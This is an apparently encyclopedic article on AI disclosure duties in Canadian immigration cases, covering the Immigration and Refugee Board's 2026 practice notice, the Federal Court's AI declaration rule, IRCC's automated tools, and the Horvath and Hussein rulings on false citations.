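# AI disclosure in immigration cases: duties on parties and duties on governments

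## How immigration decisions are made and challenged in Canada

AI disclosure in immigration cases means telling the other side, or the public, that artificial intelligence or related software was used in a case. People who bring cases to a tribunal or court, and their lawyers, may have to state in a document that they used AI to write it. Governments use software to sort applications, approve parts of them and help write refusals, and some publish descriptions of these systems. Canada is a good place to compare these duties because it has written rules for parties, written rules for government systems, and court rulings on both. The tribunal that restricts AI in parties' documents is separate from the department that automates its own decisions, and many people deal with only one of them.

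### Who decides what

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), a federal department under a minister, makes most immigration decisions in Canada. Its officers, in Canada and at embassies abroad, decide applications for visitor visas, study and work permits, permanent residence and citizenship. The department uses software to sort some applications and has published a plan for AI, its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

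The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada (IRB) is a tribunal, a body outside the ordinary courts that hears evidence and decides cases. The IRB's *Immigration and Refugee Board at a glance* describes its four divisions. The Refugee Protection Division hears refugee claims made inside Canada, and the Refugee Appeal Division hears appeals from those decisions. The Immigration Division decides whether the law bars someone from entering or staying, and it reviews detentions by the border agency. The Immigration Appeal Division hears appeals from, among others, people whose relatives IRCC has refused and permanent residents who face removal.

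The IRB is independent of IRCC. In a briefing for its deputy minister, IRCC (2024) counted over 600 funded positions for the IRB's decision-makers, known as members. Members of the Refugee Protection Division and the Immigration Division are public servants. The federal cabinet chooses the members of the two appeal divisions on the immigration minister's recommendation, usually for three years at first, with no guarantee of another term. The minister whose officers refuse a visa therefore also recommends the people who may hear the appeal, but members decide each case independently.

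The IRB and IRCC treat AI differently. The IRB's *Practice notice* (2026), in force since September 7, 2026, requires parties, such as refugee claimants, to declare when they have used AI to write or materially change a document. The IRB (2026) also announced that its internal policies prohibit the use of AI in preparing and deciding cases. The notice does not cover applications to IRCC, such as those for study permits, and the department may run software on them.

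### Files that pass through both bodies

Family sponsorship is the clearest example of a case that moves from IRCC to the IRB. When a citizen or permanent resident sponsors a relative abroad and an officer refuses the visa, section 63 of the Government of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001) lets the sponsor appeal to the IRB's Immigration Appeal Division. The minister becomes the opposing party, represented by a Canada Border Services Agency officer. According to the IRB's *Step 2*, a guide for people who appeal, the minister has 60 days to send the sponsorship file to the sponsor and the tribunal. This file, called the appeal record, contains the reasons for the refusal and counts as evidence. The sponsor then has 60 days to submit documents, and the IRB's rules on AI apply to them.

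A sponsorship appeal gives the sponsor a broader review than a court would. The IRB's *Sponsorship Appeals* (2008), a paper by its legal staff, describes a fresh hearing "in a broad sense", at which the member can take new evidence and consider issues that the visa officer never saw. A flaw in IRCC's handling of the file therefore does less lasting damage, because a person looks at the whole matter again. However, the IRB's *Make a sponsorship appeal* states that a sponsor cannot appeal if the officer found the relative inadmissible for serious crime, organized crime, security reasons or human rights violations.

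Refugee claims also begin with an officer, from IRCC or the border agency, who decides whether the claim is eligible to go to the IRB. Parliament narrowed eligibility in March 2026, as the Government of Canada's *New immigration and asylum measures from Bill C-12* (2026) explains. The IRB no longer receives claims made more than a year after the person first entered Canada, if that entry was after June 24, 2020. It also no longer receives claims from people who crossed the land border from the United States between official ports of entry and claimed more than 14 days later. Both rules apply to claims made on or after June 3, 2025.

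People excluded by the new rules can still get a pre-removal risk assessment, in which an IRCC officer considers whether they would face persecution, torture or similar harm if Canada sent them back. The law moves these claimants from a tribunal that keeps AI out of its decisions to a department that uses automation. That alone does not show that IRCC uses software in their assessments. In August 2026, the Federal Court posted a notice of constitutional challenges to the new provisions.

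Many people never reach the IRB. Section 63 gives no appeal to a visitor, student or temporary worker whom IRCC refuses. Sponsors who applied through the class for partners already living in Canada have no appeal either, according to Steps to Justice's *Find out if you can appeal to the IAD*. Both groups can only go to the Federal Court. Most Canadian rulings on IRCC's software come from such permit refusals.

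### What the Federal Court asks

The Federal Court conducts judicial review of decisions by IRCC and the IRB. It checks whether a decision was lawful and does not decide the application afresh. If the applicant wins, the case normally goes back for a new decision, which can be another refusal.

Under section 72 of the Act, applicants must use up any right of appeal and then get the Court's permission, called leave, before a judge will hear their case. They have 15 days to apply for leave if the matter arose in Canada and 60 days if it arose abroad. A judge usually decides whether to grant leave from the papers alone, and nobody can appeal that decision.

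Once a case gets through, the applicant can attack the process, the substance of the decision, or both. The attack on process rests on procedural fairness, the duty to give a person affected by a decision a fair process, such as notice, a hearing or reasons. How much the duty demands depends on context. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the method in 1999 in *Baker v Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)*, the case of a Jamaican domestic worker with four Canadian-born children who asked to apply for permanent residence without first leaving the country. The Court named five factors and left the list open:

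- how closely the decision, and the way officials reach it, resembles a court's work;
- the scheme of the statute, including whether it provides an appeal;
- how much the decision matters to the person;
- whether officials gave the person a legitimate expectation of some particular procedure;
- the procedures that the agency itself has chosen.

The Court held that Baker had no right to an oral hearing but did have a right to reasons, and that the officer's internal notes counted as reasons. It also set aside the refusal because the way the notes dwelt on her children and psychiatric history created a reasonable apprehension of bias. Baker would have had little to argue from if the notes had not been disclosed.

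Visa applicants are owed a level of procedural fairness near the bottom of the scale that *Baker* created. The Federal Court gathered the reasons from earlier rulings in *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), where an Iranian entrepreneur unsuccessfully challenged a work permit refusal and also objected to IRCC's software. Foreigners have no unqualified right to enter Canada, and they must put forward a complete and convincing application. Officers need not give them a "running score" of its weaknesses, since that would amount to advance notice of a refusal. A refused applicant can often apply again, so the harm is usually smaller than in a deportation. The duty grows when an officer doubts that the applicant's information is credible, accurate or genuine, and the officer may then have to raise the doubt and let the applicant respond.

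This reasoning is open to question even under *Baker*. The chance to reapply supports a lighter duty, but the lack of any appeal supports a heavier one, and the visa cases give far more weight to the chance to reapply. Majid Haghshenas argued that the refusal was final and hurt his life and business, and Justice Brown answered that this was not the law. Reapplying is a good remedy when the first application was badly prepared or handled by a careless officer, but a poor one if the fault lies in software that will also process the second application.

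When someone challenges the substance of a decision, judges apply the test that the Supreme Court set in 2019 in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov*, a dispute over the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. They presume that the standard is reasonableness. Under that standard, a judge starts from the decision-maker's reasons and looks for "justification, transparency and intelligibility", rather than asking whether he or she would have reached the same result. The reasoning must be coherent and fit the law and the evidence. The challenger must prove a flaw serious enough to undermine the decision, and the judge will not reweigh the evidence except in exceptional circumstances. Judges give officials much less room on procedural fairness, and decide for themselves whether the process was fair.

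*Vavilov* puts great weight on written reasons, but an AI tool may push a file toward refusal before an officer writes any. The judge will learn of this only if the reasons or the record contain some trace of it. In *Fair Process*, a law thesis on IRCC's automated systems, Tao (2025) argues that a poor understanding of the process damages review of both fairness and reasonableness. Tao proposes writing procedural protections into the immigration statute so that they apply before a refusal instead of after one.

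### What papers an applicant can get

A refused applicant first receives a letter, which often gives little explanation. Haghshenas learned from his letter that the officer was not satisfied he would leave Canada at the end of his stay, "based on the purpose of your visit". The reasoning was in the notes the officer had typed into the Global Case Management System, IRCC's case database. The officer wrote there that a plan for an elevator business forecast profits of over $540,000 in its first year without evidence of any clients. Courts treat such notes as part of the reasons for a decision. Haghshenas complained that IRCC had not sent them with the letter, but Justice Brown rejected the complaint because applicants who want the notes must ask for them. IRCC now attaches officer decision notes to some refusal letters.

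Applicants who challenge a decision in court can request the reasons for it under Rule 9 of the Government of Canada's *Federal Courts Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection Rules* (1993). If their application for leave states that they have no written reasons, the Court's registry asks the decision-maker for them. The decision-maker must promptly send either the reasons or a notice that no recorded reasons exist. The applicant then has 30 days to file evidence and argument. Zerai (2026) reports in *Federal Court Updates Practice Guidelines for Immigration and Refugee Proceedings* that a special order adds 90 days to that limit because of a backlog.

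The tribunal record is the fullest set of papers. The Rules use "tribunal" for any person or body that decided the matter, including a single visa officer at an embassy. Rule 17 requires the decision-maker to hand over the decision, the reasons, any transcript and "all relevant documents" in its possession or control, but only after a judge has granted leave. Before then, a judge may order particular documents needed to decide on leave, and the applicant ordinarily cannot cross-examine anyone who has sworn a statement for the government.

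An applicant who suspects that software influenced a refusal must persuade a judge to grant leave, or permission for the case to proceed, before seeing the documents most likely to prove it. Applicants who are denied leave may never see those documents. Those who get leave may still have to argue that a sorting tool's output is a "relevant" document.

### Four kinds of tool

People on both sides of these cases use "AI" loosely, and much of the software in dispute involves no machine learning. The simplest tools apply rules written by officers. An officer might specify that people who have held a Canadian visa before go to a faster queue, and the software checks each application against that condition. Anyone who can see the rule can understand it and argue against it.

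IRCC uses statistical models, which it calls advanced analytics, to find patterns in past applications and use them to sort new ones. The main example is its system for sorting visitor visa applications from abroad. The patterns may be hard to explain to an applicant, and if past officers treated some group unfairly, a model built on their decisions can repeat the unfairness.

Display tools rearrange information for a human reader. Chinook, the one that has come up most in court, shows officers application data in a spreadsheet and offers pre-written reasons for refusal. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, report IRCC's position that the tool uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. In *Haghshenas*, however, Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled the input to the decision. Whether or not Chinook uses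 AI, an officer who works from its spreadsheet may miss information that the spreadsheet leaves out.

Generative AI produces new text, some of it false. IRCC has used it to help prepare refusal letters, and applicants and their lawyers use it to draft submissions. It is the only kind of tool discussed here that both sides use to write documents that a decision-maker or judge will read.

### Declarations and notices

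An AI declaration is a statement in a filed document that AI was used to create or change its content, and it applies only to the case in which it is filed. The Immigration and Refugee Board (IRB) also requires the declaration to name the person who checked the content, so the tribunal knows whom to question if a cited ruling does not exist.

The Canadian government gives notice of its automated systems mainly through algorithmic impact assessments. These are published questionnaires that departments must complete under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a set of internal government rules. An assessment gives a system's purpose and how much risk the department thinks it carries, but not what the system did with any particular application. For that, an applicant has to look in the refusal letter, the officer's notes and, if a judge grants leave, the tribunal record.

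## The Immigration and Refugee Board's 2026 notice on AI and its rule for its own members

On July 10, 2026, IRB chair Manon Brassard signed a practice notice on AI that applies in all four of the tribunal's divisions. Parties may use AI for some documents if they declare it, but not to write a person's own testimony. The IRB's members follow a separate internal rule.

### Why the IRB acted

The IRB had about 300,000 refugee claims waiting at the end of 2025. In the IRB's *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan* (2026), the chairperson listed the growing use of AI by claimants and their representatives among the things that could disrupt its work. The news outlet Western Standard, relaying a report in The Globe and Mail, described the complaint that submissions padded with AI text make cases more complex without making them stronger, and that staff lose time checking court rulings that turn out not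 to exist.

AI can now write a claimant a detailed story for free. Max Berger, an immigration lawyer, warned in the same report that it could replace "ghost consultants", unlicensed advisers long accused of making up persecution stories for clients.

It is hard to tell how common this is. Alota (2026), in *AI Reshaping Canada's Immigration Fraud Battle*, reports that IRCC confirmed that applicants and their representatives increasingly use generative AI for letters, forms and supporting narratives, and that some of the resulting applications were fraudulent. The department did not disclose how many, or whether it counts them separately.

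### Duties that cover every document

The notice binds the parties to a case and their counsel, including people who represent themselves. It defines AI broadly, as technology that can simulate human-like capabilities such as learning, reasoning and problem-solving. But the main duties apply only where AI has generated content or materially changed it, so a lawyer whose email program uses machine learning to filter spam does not have to declare it.

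Parties are responsible for everything they present. Anyone who builds a case with AI must make sure that the content is accurate and verifiable, and must systematically check legal principles and case citations against reliable sources. The IRB lists legal databases, official government websites, established commercial publishers and trusted public services such as CanLII, the free online library of Canadian rulings, as reliable sources. It excludes the AI-generated summaries that some of these sources now offer. If a lawyer finds a case with a chatbot, someone must therefore check the ruling itself, because a database's AI summary doesn't count as verification.

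Parties should also be ready to answer questions about how they used AI to generate material, and they must be able to establish on request that their documents are authentic and accurate. Refugee claimants faced a 24-month wait at the end of 2025, so a member may ask about a document two years after the claimant wrote it. Anyone who kept no drafts will find the question hard to answer.

Two other instructions use "should", while the duty to verify uses "must". Parties should not fill their submissions with AI-generated material unrelated to the facts of their case, and the IRB cites *Messa*, a 2025 Federal Court ruling, on this point. They should also be careful about what they type into AI tools, because some do not keep information secure. The IRB describes the privacy risk in general terms, but it can be serious for refugee claimants, whose accounts may name relatives still living near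 the people they fled.

### The declaration and the name in it

The IRB supplies the wording of the declaration. In it, the party states that AI created or materially changed text in the document, and that a named person has reviewed and verified all the AI-generated content and the authenticity of every legal authority cited. Parties may also state which software they used, for what purpose and in which paragraphs.

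The IRB does not specify who may fill in the blank for the name in its template. The federal Trademarks Opposition Board requires almost the same declaration, but it must appear in the first paragraph and name either the party or the party's trademark agent, according to Mondaq's *New practice notice for the Trademarks Opposition Board*. At the IRB, the natural choice is the lawyer or consultant on the file. A claimant without one would have to give their own name or that of a helper willing to vouch for the law in the document.

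Lawyers who are named may still have too little time to check. In a briefing for a parliamentary committee, *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration (CIMM)* (2026), the IRB reported that 271 counsel hold over 109,000 complete refugee cases, about 400 each and more than half of all claims ready for scheduling. Lawyers with that many files have the most to gain from drafting with AI, but also the least time to read every ruling it cites.

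### A claimant's story polished by a chatbot

Every refugee claimant gives a written account, called the basis of claim narrative, of what happened and why they fear going home. The IRB forbids parties to use AI to generate or materially change this narrative or any other content that reports a person's evidence, such as an affidavit or witness statement. It also forbids using AI to create or alter photographs, videos, screenshots or other supporting evidence. Declaring a forbidden use does not excuse it, because the duty to declare applies to permitted uses.

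The ban has one exception, for minor help such as spellcheck, grammar correction and formatting, as long as the tool does not generate the evidence or materially change it. Suppose a woman writes her account in uneven English and asks a chatbot for clearer wording. If the chatbot only fixes the spelling, she has done nothing wrong and has nothing to declare. But the same request might lead it to reorder events, replace her phrases and smooth over gaps, which would rewrite her account and fall outside the exception.

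Even grammar correction can change evidence. "They come to my house and ask for my brother" may describe one visit or many. If a tool changes "come" to "came", the sentence suggests a single visit, while "used to come" suggests repeated visits. A member may later ask the claimant why her testimony differs from her form. The IRB does not define a "material" change. People who read English poorly are the most likely to need the correction and the least able to notice that it has changed their meaning.

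The IRB's stated reason for the ban is that such evidence must come from a person's own knowledge and experience. This matters because refugee claims often depend on whether the claimant is believable. A member can compare the written narrative with what the claimant told an officer at the start and with the answers given at the hearing. If a chatbot has added a plausible date or a second threat to a thin account, an inconsistency may come from the chatbot rather than the claimant. The ban therefore also protects truthful claimants, because an invented detail they never noticed can make them look like liars.

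The reason is even stronger for claims that the IRB accepts based on documents alone. Berger pointed to the oral hearing as the main safeguard against invented stories, but the law lets the Refugee Protection Division accept a claim without one. It did so about 11,900 times in 2025, in 15% of the claims it finalized. The division limits this route to types of claim that usually succeed, requires personal documents such as a passport or police report, and excludes any case with credibility concerns. However, AI is good at writing fluent, consistent stories, which give a member little reason for concern.

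Honest claimants also have a reason to want polished text. *Federal Court criticizes refugee division's finding that Ethiopian lawyer's letter is fraudulent* (Carolino, 2026) describes the case of Adem, an Ethiopian claimant who filed a supporting letter from a lawyer. The Refugee Protection Division found the letter fraudulent because of its grammatical errors. The Federal Court allowed Adem's challenge in 2026, noting that the lawyer was not writing in his first language. A claimant who hears that Adem had to go to court to win may well conclude that clumsy English is dangerous.

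### A machine-translated police report

The IRB is stricter about translation and transcription than about other permitted uses of AI. Parties must always disclose these two uses, even if the AI gave only minor help. The notice also points to the rules of all four divisions, which require a human translator's declaration with each translated document. The translator must state whether AI assisted. New rules for the Refugee Protection Division took effect on November 3, 2026. According to *Refugee Claim Rules Change Under New RPD Rules* (satinderbains, 2026), they change the division's procedures for translations, so claimants there should check the current requirement.

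A claimant who photographs a police report in Spanish, translates it with a phone app and files the English result has therefore not done enough, even if they disclose the app. A human translator must take responsibility for the text. The translator may start from the app's version but must declare this, and can catch important errors, such as a complaint translated as a charge. The original report remains evidence in its own right. But a claimant who uses an AI tool to sharpen a blurred stamp or restore a missing line in the photograph has altered supporting evidence, which the IRB forbids.

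Translation also complicates the ban on AI-written narratives. When a claimant writes a story in Tigrinya and software translates it into English, the software generates every English word of the evidence, so the ban, read literally, would apply. The better reading is that the specific rule on translation governs, because the IRB could hardly require disclosure of a use it prohibits outright. On that reading, claimants may write in their own language, use machine translation, have a human translator check and sign the result, and disclose the software. Dictating the story to a phone's speech-to-text software should be permissible too, again with disclosure.

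### Legal argument drafted by AI

Parties have the most freedom with legal argument, which is not evidence. A lawyer may ask a chatbot to draft a whole submission, for example on whether a claimant could live safely in another part of the home country. The lawyer must then include the declaration, name whoever checked the draft, and confirm that each cited ruling exists and supports the point. The lawyer should also cut general passages about refugee law that do not bear on the client's facts.

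The duty to declare is less clear when AI is used only for research. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for relevant cases, reads them on CanLII and writes the argument unaided, AI has arguably generated no content for the document, so the duty to declare does not arise, though the duty to be accurate still applies.

### Claimants without a lawyer or fluent English or French

The ban is hardest on people who have nobody to write for them. In comments on the new rules for the Refugee Protection Division, the Canadian Council for Refugees (CCR, 2026), a network of organizations that help refugees, wrote that some claimants struggle to complete requirements on a smartphone and that many speak neither English nor French. Its member organizations help where they can, generally without funding for that work. The CCR also considered some of the new questions about the basis of a claim too complex for people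 without a lawyer. The comments are about the rules, not the AI notice, but they describe the people who would be most tempted to use a chatbot.

These claimants must also prepare the story early. Under the asylum reforms, claimants submit the basis of their claim to the government before it refers them to the IRB, according to the Canada Gazette's *Rules Amending the Refugee Protection Division Rules* (2026), published when the rules were still a proposal. The reforms came into force by November 3, according to the IRCC's *Program delivery update* (2026). A claimant may therefore write the story for a department before dealing with the IRB. The IRB's ban on AI expressly includes basis of claim narratives, so it presumably covers the story once it reaches the IRB, and by then the claimant may already have broken a rule that he or she had no reason to look up.

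The notice restricts only AI. A lawyer, friend, volunteer or paid consultant may still turn a person's halting account into an orderly narrative, and the notice does not require anyone to declare it. One can defend this difference because a good lawyer questions the client, knows which gaps to ask about, and answers to a professional regulator. But a ghost consultant has no regulator and may invent freely, while a chatbot can ask questions too. The ban removes the cheapest form of ghostwriting but leaves human ghostwriting available to people who can pay for it.

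The IRB could narrow the gap while keeping the ban, for instance by publishing examples of acceptable corrections or telling claimants plainly that they may write in their own language and use a translator. Guideline 8, its existing policy on access to its proceedings, recognizes that some claimants need accommodations. A claimant with a disability who cannot write without an AI tool might ask for an accommodation under that policy, though the notice doesn't give this example.

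### What happens to a party who does not comply

Under section 5 of the notice, the IRB "may" act against a party who does not follow it, so any consequences are discretionary. The Canada Industrial Relations Board, another federal tribunal, has a similar policy. Its *Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Parties* (2025) has applied to labour cases since November 1, 2025, and states that the board may reject all or part of a submission, dismiss an application or complaint, or decline to respond to a request for information. The same penalty would harm a refugee claimant far more than an employer in a labour dispute, because a claimant whose narrative is rejected has little else to rely on.

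A member who concludes that a chatbot wrote a claimant's narrative may also stop believing the rest of the claim, whatever formal penalty the IRB applies. The minister can ask the IRB to vacate, or cancel, refugee protection that rested on misrepresentation, so an invented detail can put a claimant's protection at risk years after it is granted. The Western Standard reports that applicants can face a five-year ban from Canada in confirmed fraud cases.

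### Government lawyers and government software

The government is a party in many IRB cases. The minister opposes the sponsor in family sponsorship appeals and may intervene in refugee claims. The minister intervened in 7% of the refugee claims decided between April and December 2025, mostly in writing. The definition of "parties" does not exempt the minister or the minister's counsel, so a government lawyer who drafts a submission with AI must declare that use, name the person who checked the submission and avoid padding.

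It is less clear how the IRB's rule applies to evidence from government software. IRCC uses machine learning to flag suspicious applications, spot irregular travel patterns and detect altered documents, such as bank statements and academic records. The IRB requires a declaration whenever a party uses AI to generate content for a document it submits. If the minister's lawyer files a report in which software marked a claimant's bank statement as altered, that finding seems to be such content. If so, the lawyer would have to name a person who had verified the finding, presumably by examining the statement. However, the declaration's fixed wording refers to AI creating "text", while the duty covers "content", so the minister could argue that a score or an image match needs no declaration.

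Such evidence has appeared in Canadian cases before. Canadian Lawyer's *AI on trial* counted 388 Canadian decisions between early 2021 and mid-2025 that mention AI, some involving facial recognition. The IRB and the Federal Court together accounted for nearly half of the cases in 2022 and 2023.

The IRB's notice may also cover refusal letters written with AI. If an IRCC officer uses generative AI to help write a letter refusing a sponsored spouse, the letter is written for the applicant, but the minister later sends it to the IRB as part of the appeal record. The Federal Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) would not apply to such a letter, because the court's declaration covers documents that parties prepared for litigation. The IRB's notice has no such limit. It applies to content "for a document submitted to the IRB", which could mean any document that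 ends up there or only one written with the IRB in mind.

The notice would not cover sorting software on either reading. If a model sends an application to a slower queue but adds no text to the file, the minister submits no AI-generated content and has nothing to declare. A party can use the notice only where the software's work appears in a document. A claimant who suspects that AI was used in other ways can ask the member to question the minister's counsel, since the duty to answer questions about AI-generated material also applies to the government.

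### The rule for members

In the news release that accompanied the notice, the IRB announced that its internal policies and directives prohibit staff from using AI to prepare and decide cases and set safeguards for other work. People who use AI in that other work remain accountable for its quality and accuracy. The notice, which parties have to read, does not mention the prohibition. An IRB spokesperson repeated it to the magazine Canadian Lawyer in November 2026, and Will Tao, founder of Heron Law Offices, told the magazine that IRB representatives had presented the same information at a meeting on October 16.

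The short public summary leaves questions that the full policies may answer. For example, a claimant who wants to know whether a member may use AI to condense a 200-page medical file has to infer from the words "preparing and deciding cases" that the member probably may not.

Some smaller federal tribunals publish their commitments on AI where parties will see them. The Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal's *Practice Note re* covers the tribunal's own use of AI before the parties' use. Under it, members will not use AI to make decisions, and parties are entitled to a decision by a human. The Federal Public Sector Labour Relations and Employment Board's *Practice Direction* covers members and parties in one text and calls decision-making a human responsibility. The Canada Industrial Relations Board's *Policy Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Board* (2026) is a separate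 document, but it is also public. The IRB's rule goes further in substance, because it covers preparing cases as well as deciding them, but the other tribunals gave their parties a text to hold them to.

The reach of the IRB's rule will depend on what the IRB counts as preparing a case. The IRB plans more tools to speed up file preparation and help members draft reasons in all four divisions, and it lists one called Reasons Navigator among its efficiency measures. It says the drafting tools help members work through the legal analysis without replacing them or limiting their decisions. It does not describe these tools as AI, and in the same plan it rules out AI for adjudicative decision-making. A template that takes a member through each part of the refugee definition would be compatible with the rule, but a tool that wrote paragraphs from the contents of the file would not. The Western Standard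 reported that the IRB was exploring AI to draft summaries and prepare case files, which is hard to reconcile with the prohibition as announced in July unless the IRB does not count summaries made by support staff as preparing a case.

The IRB is most likely to introduce AI in triage, the sorting of claims into different processes. After a proof-of-concept experiment, it is pursuing what it calls technology-assisted triage, first in the Refugee Protection Division. Its plan does not specify the technology. In March 2026 the IRB told a parliamentary committee that triage is "an administrative transaction, not a decision". If that view holds, AI could sort claims without breaching the rule for members.

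The stakes are lower than in IRCC's sorting of visa applications. In 2025 the IRB sent 29,300 files to the paper process and finalized 11,900 of them without a hearing. Less complex claims took 16 months on average between April and December 2025, compared with 20 months for other claims. The law lets the division accept a claim without a hearing, but not reject one, and a member can always send a file back to the hearing stream. A claimant whom software wrongly left out of the paper process would still get a hearing, but would wait months longer and probably never learn why.

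### *Horvath v Canada*

On November 3, 2026, the Federal Court ruled on a Refugee Protection Division decision that quoted a court ruling nobody could find. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) gives the background. Canada had granted refugee protection in 2016 to a man who had worked for a Hungarian police force. The federal government later received a tip that a Hungarian court had convicted him of harassing his former partner between 2015 and 2017, and asked the division to vacate his status. He said he had known nothing of the charge or conviction and that his former police colleagues had invented the case in retaliation. The division vacated his status in 2024.

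The legal question was how serious the crime was, because Article 1F(b) of the Refugee Convention denies refugee status to anyone who committed a serious non-political crime abroad before being admitted as a refugee. The division answered that Canadian courts had "consistently held" criminal harassment to be such a crime. It presented this as a quotation from the Federal Court but named no case. Justice Angus Grant found that the quotation appeared nowhere in the court's rulings and wrote that it was "completely unclear" how it came into existence.

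Justice Grant would have considered it inconsequential if the member had simply forgotten to name a real ruling, and he would not have been particularly concerned if the member had accurately paraphrased settled law without a reference. But the member quoted an authority that did not exist on the pivotal question in the case, and the quotation seemed to settle it. That is the kind of serious flaw that *Vavilov* requires. Without the quotation, the member's conclusion that harassment was a serious crime lost its main support. This was one of several errors the judge found, and he sent the case back to the division. The man may lose again if the division reaches the same conclusion on real authority.

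Nobody argued that the member had used AI, and nothing in the case shows it. Peter Ivanyi, the man's lawyer, told Canadian Lawyer that the subject never came up and that he does not believe AI was involved. The government had given the division a large volume of case law, and he thinks the member misunderstood it and was careless. The case drew attention because chatbots are known for making up quotations, but people also misquote sources. Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports that the Chief Justice promised to review errors flagged in the court's own rulings. The origin of the error made no difference to the outcome in *Horvath*, because the judge looked at how much the decision depended on the false authority.

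A party who used the same quotation before the IRB today would face more specific duties. If the minister's lawyer had asked a chatbot for authority on harassment and copied the sentence into a submission, the lawyer would have to declare the AI use and name someone who had verified that every authority was authentic. That person could not honestly sign, because a quotation without a case name cannot be looked up. If the member asked, the lawyer would have to show where the quotation came from, and the IRB could then impose consequences. If the lawyer had instead misread rulings and written the sentence without AI, there would be nothing to declare, but the lawyer would still be accountable for the error.

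A member who includes a false quotation has no declaration to sign, whether or not AI produced the error, because the IRB bans AI from members' work instead of requiring them to disclose it. The ban doesn't address errors people make without AI, and the person who loses has no statement that anyone checked the authorities. That person has to find the false quotation in the reasons and then, for most decisions to vacate, get a judge's permission to challenge the decision. The man in *Horvath* lost his status in 2024 and got his ruling in November 2026.

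## The Federal Court's AI declaration and the Hussein case

A refugee claimant who loses at the IRB, or a student whose permit IRCC refuses, may go to the Federal Court, which has a different AI rule. The court adopted its rule about two and a half years before the IRB signed its notice. The rule covers every kind of case, but immigration accounted for more than 24,000 of the almost 28,000 filings the court received in 2024, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*.

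### From a notice to a threat of sanctions

Chief Justice Paul Crampton issued the first version of the notice on December 20, 2023. A party who had used AI to generate new content for a document had to begin it with a declaration. Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) gives the original sample wording as "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document."

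The Canadian Bar Association had published a draft of the notice a month earlier and urged wider and longer consultation. According to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure, won't use automated decision-making tools*, Crampton's office replied that the draft was out of date and that the final text reflected expert feedback and two years of work by the court's technology committee.

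The court revised the notice on May 7, 2024. According to E-TIPS Newsletter's *Humans Update Federal Court Practice Notice Regarding Use of AI*, the revision answered questions from the court's AI working group, most of them about the declaration. A party can now limit the declaration to particular paragraphs. Expert reports need no declaration because, in the court's view, experts should already disclose any AI use when describing their methods.

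The 2024 text sets no penalty. The court added one in its consolidated practice guidelines of June 20, 2025, quoted by Reingold and Burns (2025) in *AI in Canada*. A party or lawyer who does not comply may have to pay part of the other side's legal expenses, known as costs, or explain why the court should not hold them in contempt.

### What a party must declare

The Federal Court requires declarations only for generative AI, which it defines as a system that can create new content. Parties and their lawyers must make a declaration when AI directly supplied content for a document they prepared for litigation and filed. The court compares this role to "that of a co-author". No declaration is necessary if AI only criticizes a draft or suggests changes, and the writer considers them and makes them by hand. The rule also excludes voice recognition and other programs that follow pre-set instructions.

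Justice Alan Diner, who then chaired the court's technology committee, explained the borderline cases in a video the court posted on YouTube in November 2024. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reports that his test is whether AI has done something the writer would otherwise have done or handed to an associate or a student. By that test, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare it, even after confirming that every case exists. Someone who asks AI to assess the other side's argument and pastes parts of the answer into a submission must also declare it. AI translation usually needs a declaration too, but a grammar check does not.

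Diner's answer on research is stricter than the notice, which refers to content that AI supplied for the document itself. A lawyer who read only the notice could reasonably conclude that a chatbot's list of cases, once checked, needs no mention. The IRB's notice also leaves open whether using AI for research must be disclosed.

The declaration goes in the document's first paragraph. A lawyer who takes over a file must make their best efforts to find out whether earlier documents contain AI content, and Diner advises declaring a suspicion if nobody can confirm it. People who represent themselves have the same duty as lawyers. The court acknowledges that lawyers already owe it professional duties, but reasons that it would be unfair to put special AI duties only on people without a lawyer.

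The court promises that a declaration will not, "in and of itself", lead a judge to draw an adverse inference, so a judge should not treat an argument as careless or weak merely because AI helped to write it. But whoever signs a document is still responsible for its accuracy, and the purpose of the declaration is to prompt closer scrutiny. Crampton told National Magazine that the other side may check each citation much more carefully if it knows that AI was involved. Declaring AI use therefore puts a party at a slight disadvantage, which a party that stays silent avoids unless somebody notices a false citation.

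### The exemption for tribunal records

The notice expressly excludes certified tribunal records "submitted by tribunals or other third-party decision-makers". In an immigration case, that record includes the officer's notes, so the court's rule does not require anyone to declare that generative AI wrote part of a note. It also does not require a declaration for a refusal letter, which would fall outside the notice anyway because officers do not write it for litigation.

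The government does have to comply as a litigant. If the minister's lawyer drafts a legal argument with a chatbot, or an official uses one to write part of an affidavit for the case, the document's first paragraph must disclose it. But the judge is reviewing the officer's decision, and the declaration covers only the documents written to defend that decision.

In its notice, the court lists "the use of generative decision-making tools by government officials" among the concerns it has to address, and recognizes that the bodies whose decisions people challenge may increasingly rely on AI. It gives no reason for leaving their records out of the declaration requirement. One plausible reason is that a record should reach the judge as it stood when the officer made the decision. That would be a good argument against inserting a declaration into an old letter, but the department could attach a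 covering statement without altering the record.

### *Hussein*: two false cases and four directions

In the leading case on the duty to declare, Wael Mostafa Aly Hussein and two other applicants challenged an immigration decision. Their lawyer asked the court to admit new evidence and extend the deadline for filing their main set of papers. The court could not find some of the rulings he cited.

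He had taken them from Visto.ai, a research tool made for Canadian immigration and refugee lawyers, without checking them. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025), the tool invented two cases. It also invented the legal test for admitting evidence that the original decision-maker never saw, and cited a real but unrelated case to support it. This last error is the hardest to catch, because checking only that the case exists would not reveal it.

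The court directed the lawyer to file copies of his authorities. He described the missing ones as "mis-cited" and admitted using AI only after four directions. Associate Judge Catharine Moore found that this "amounts to an attempt to mislead the Court". She wrote that she might have been more sympathetic if he had explained when the court first asked. She accepted AI as a valid tool for lawyers, as long as they declare its use and a person verifies the output.

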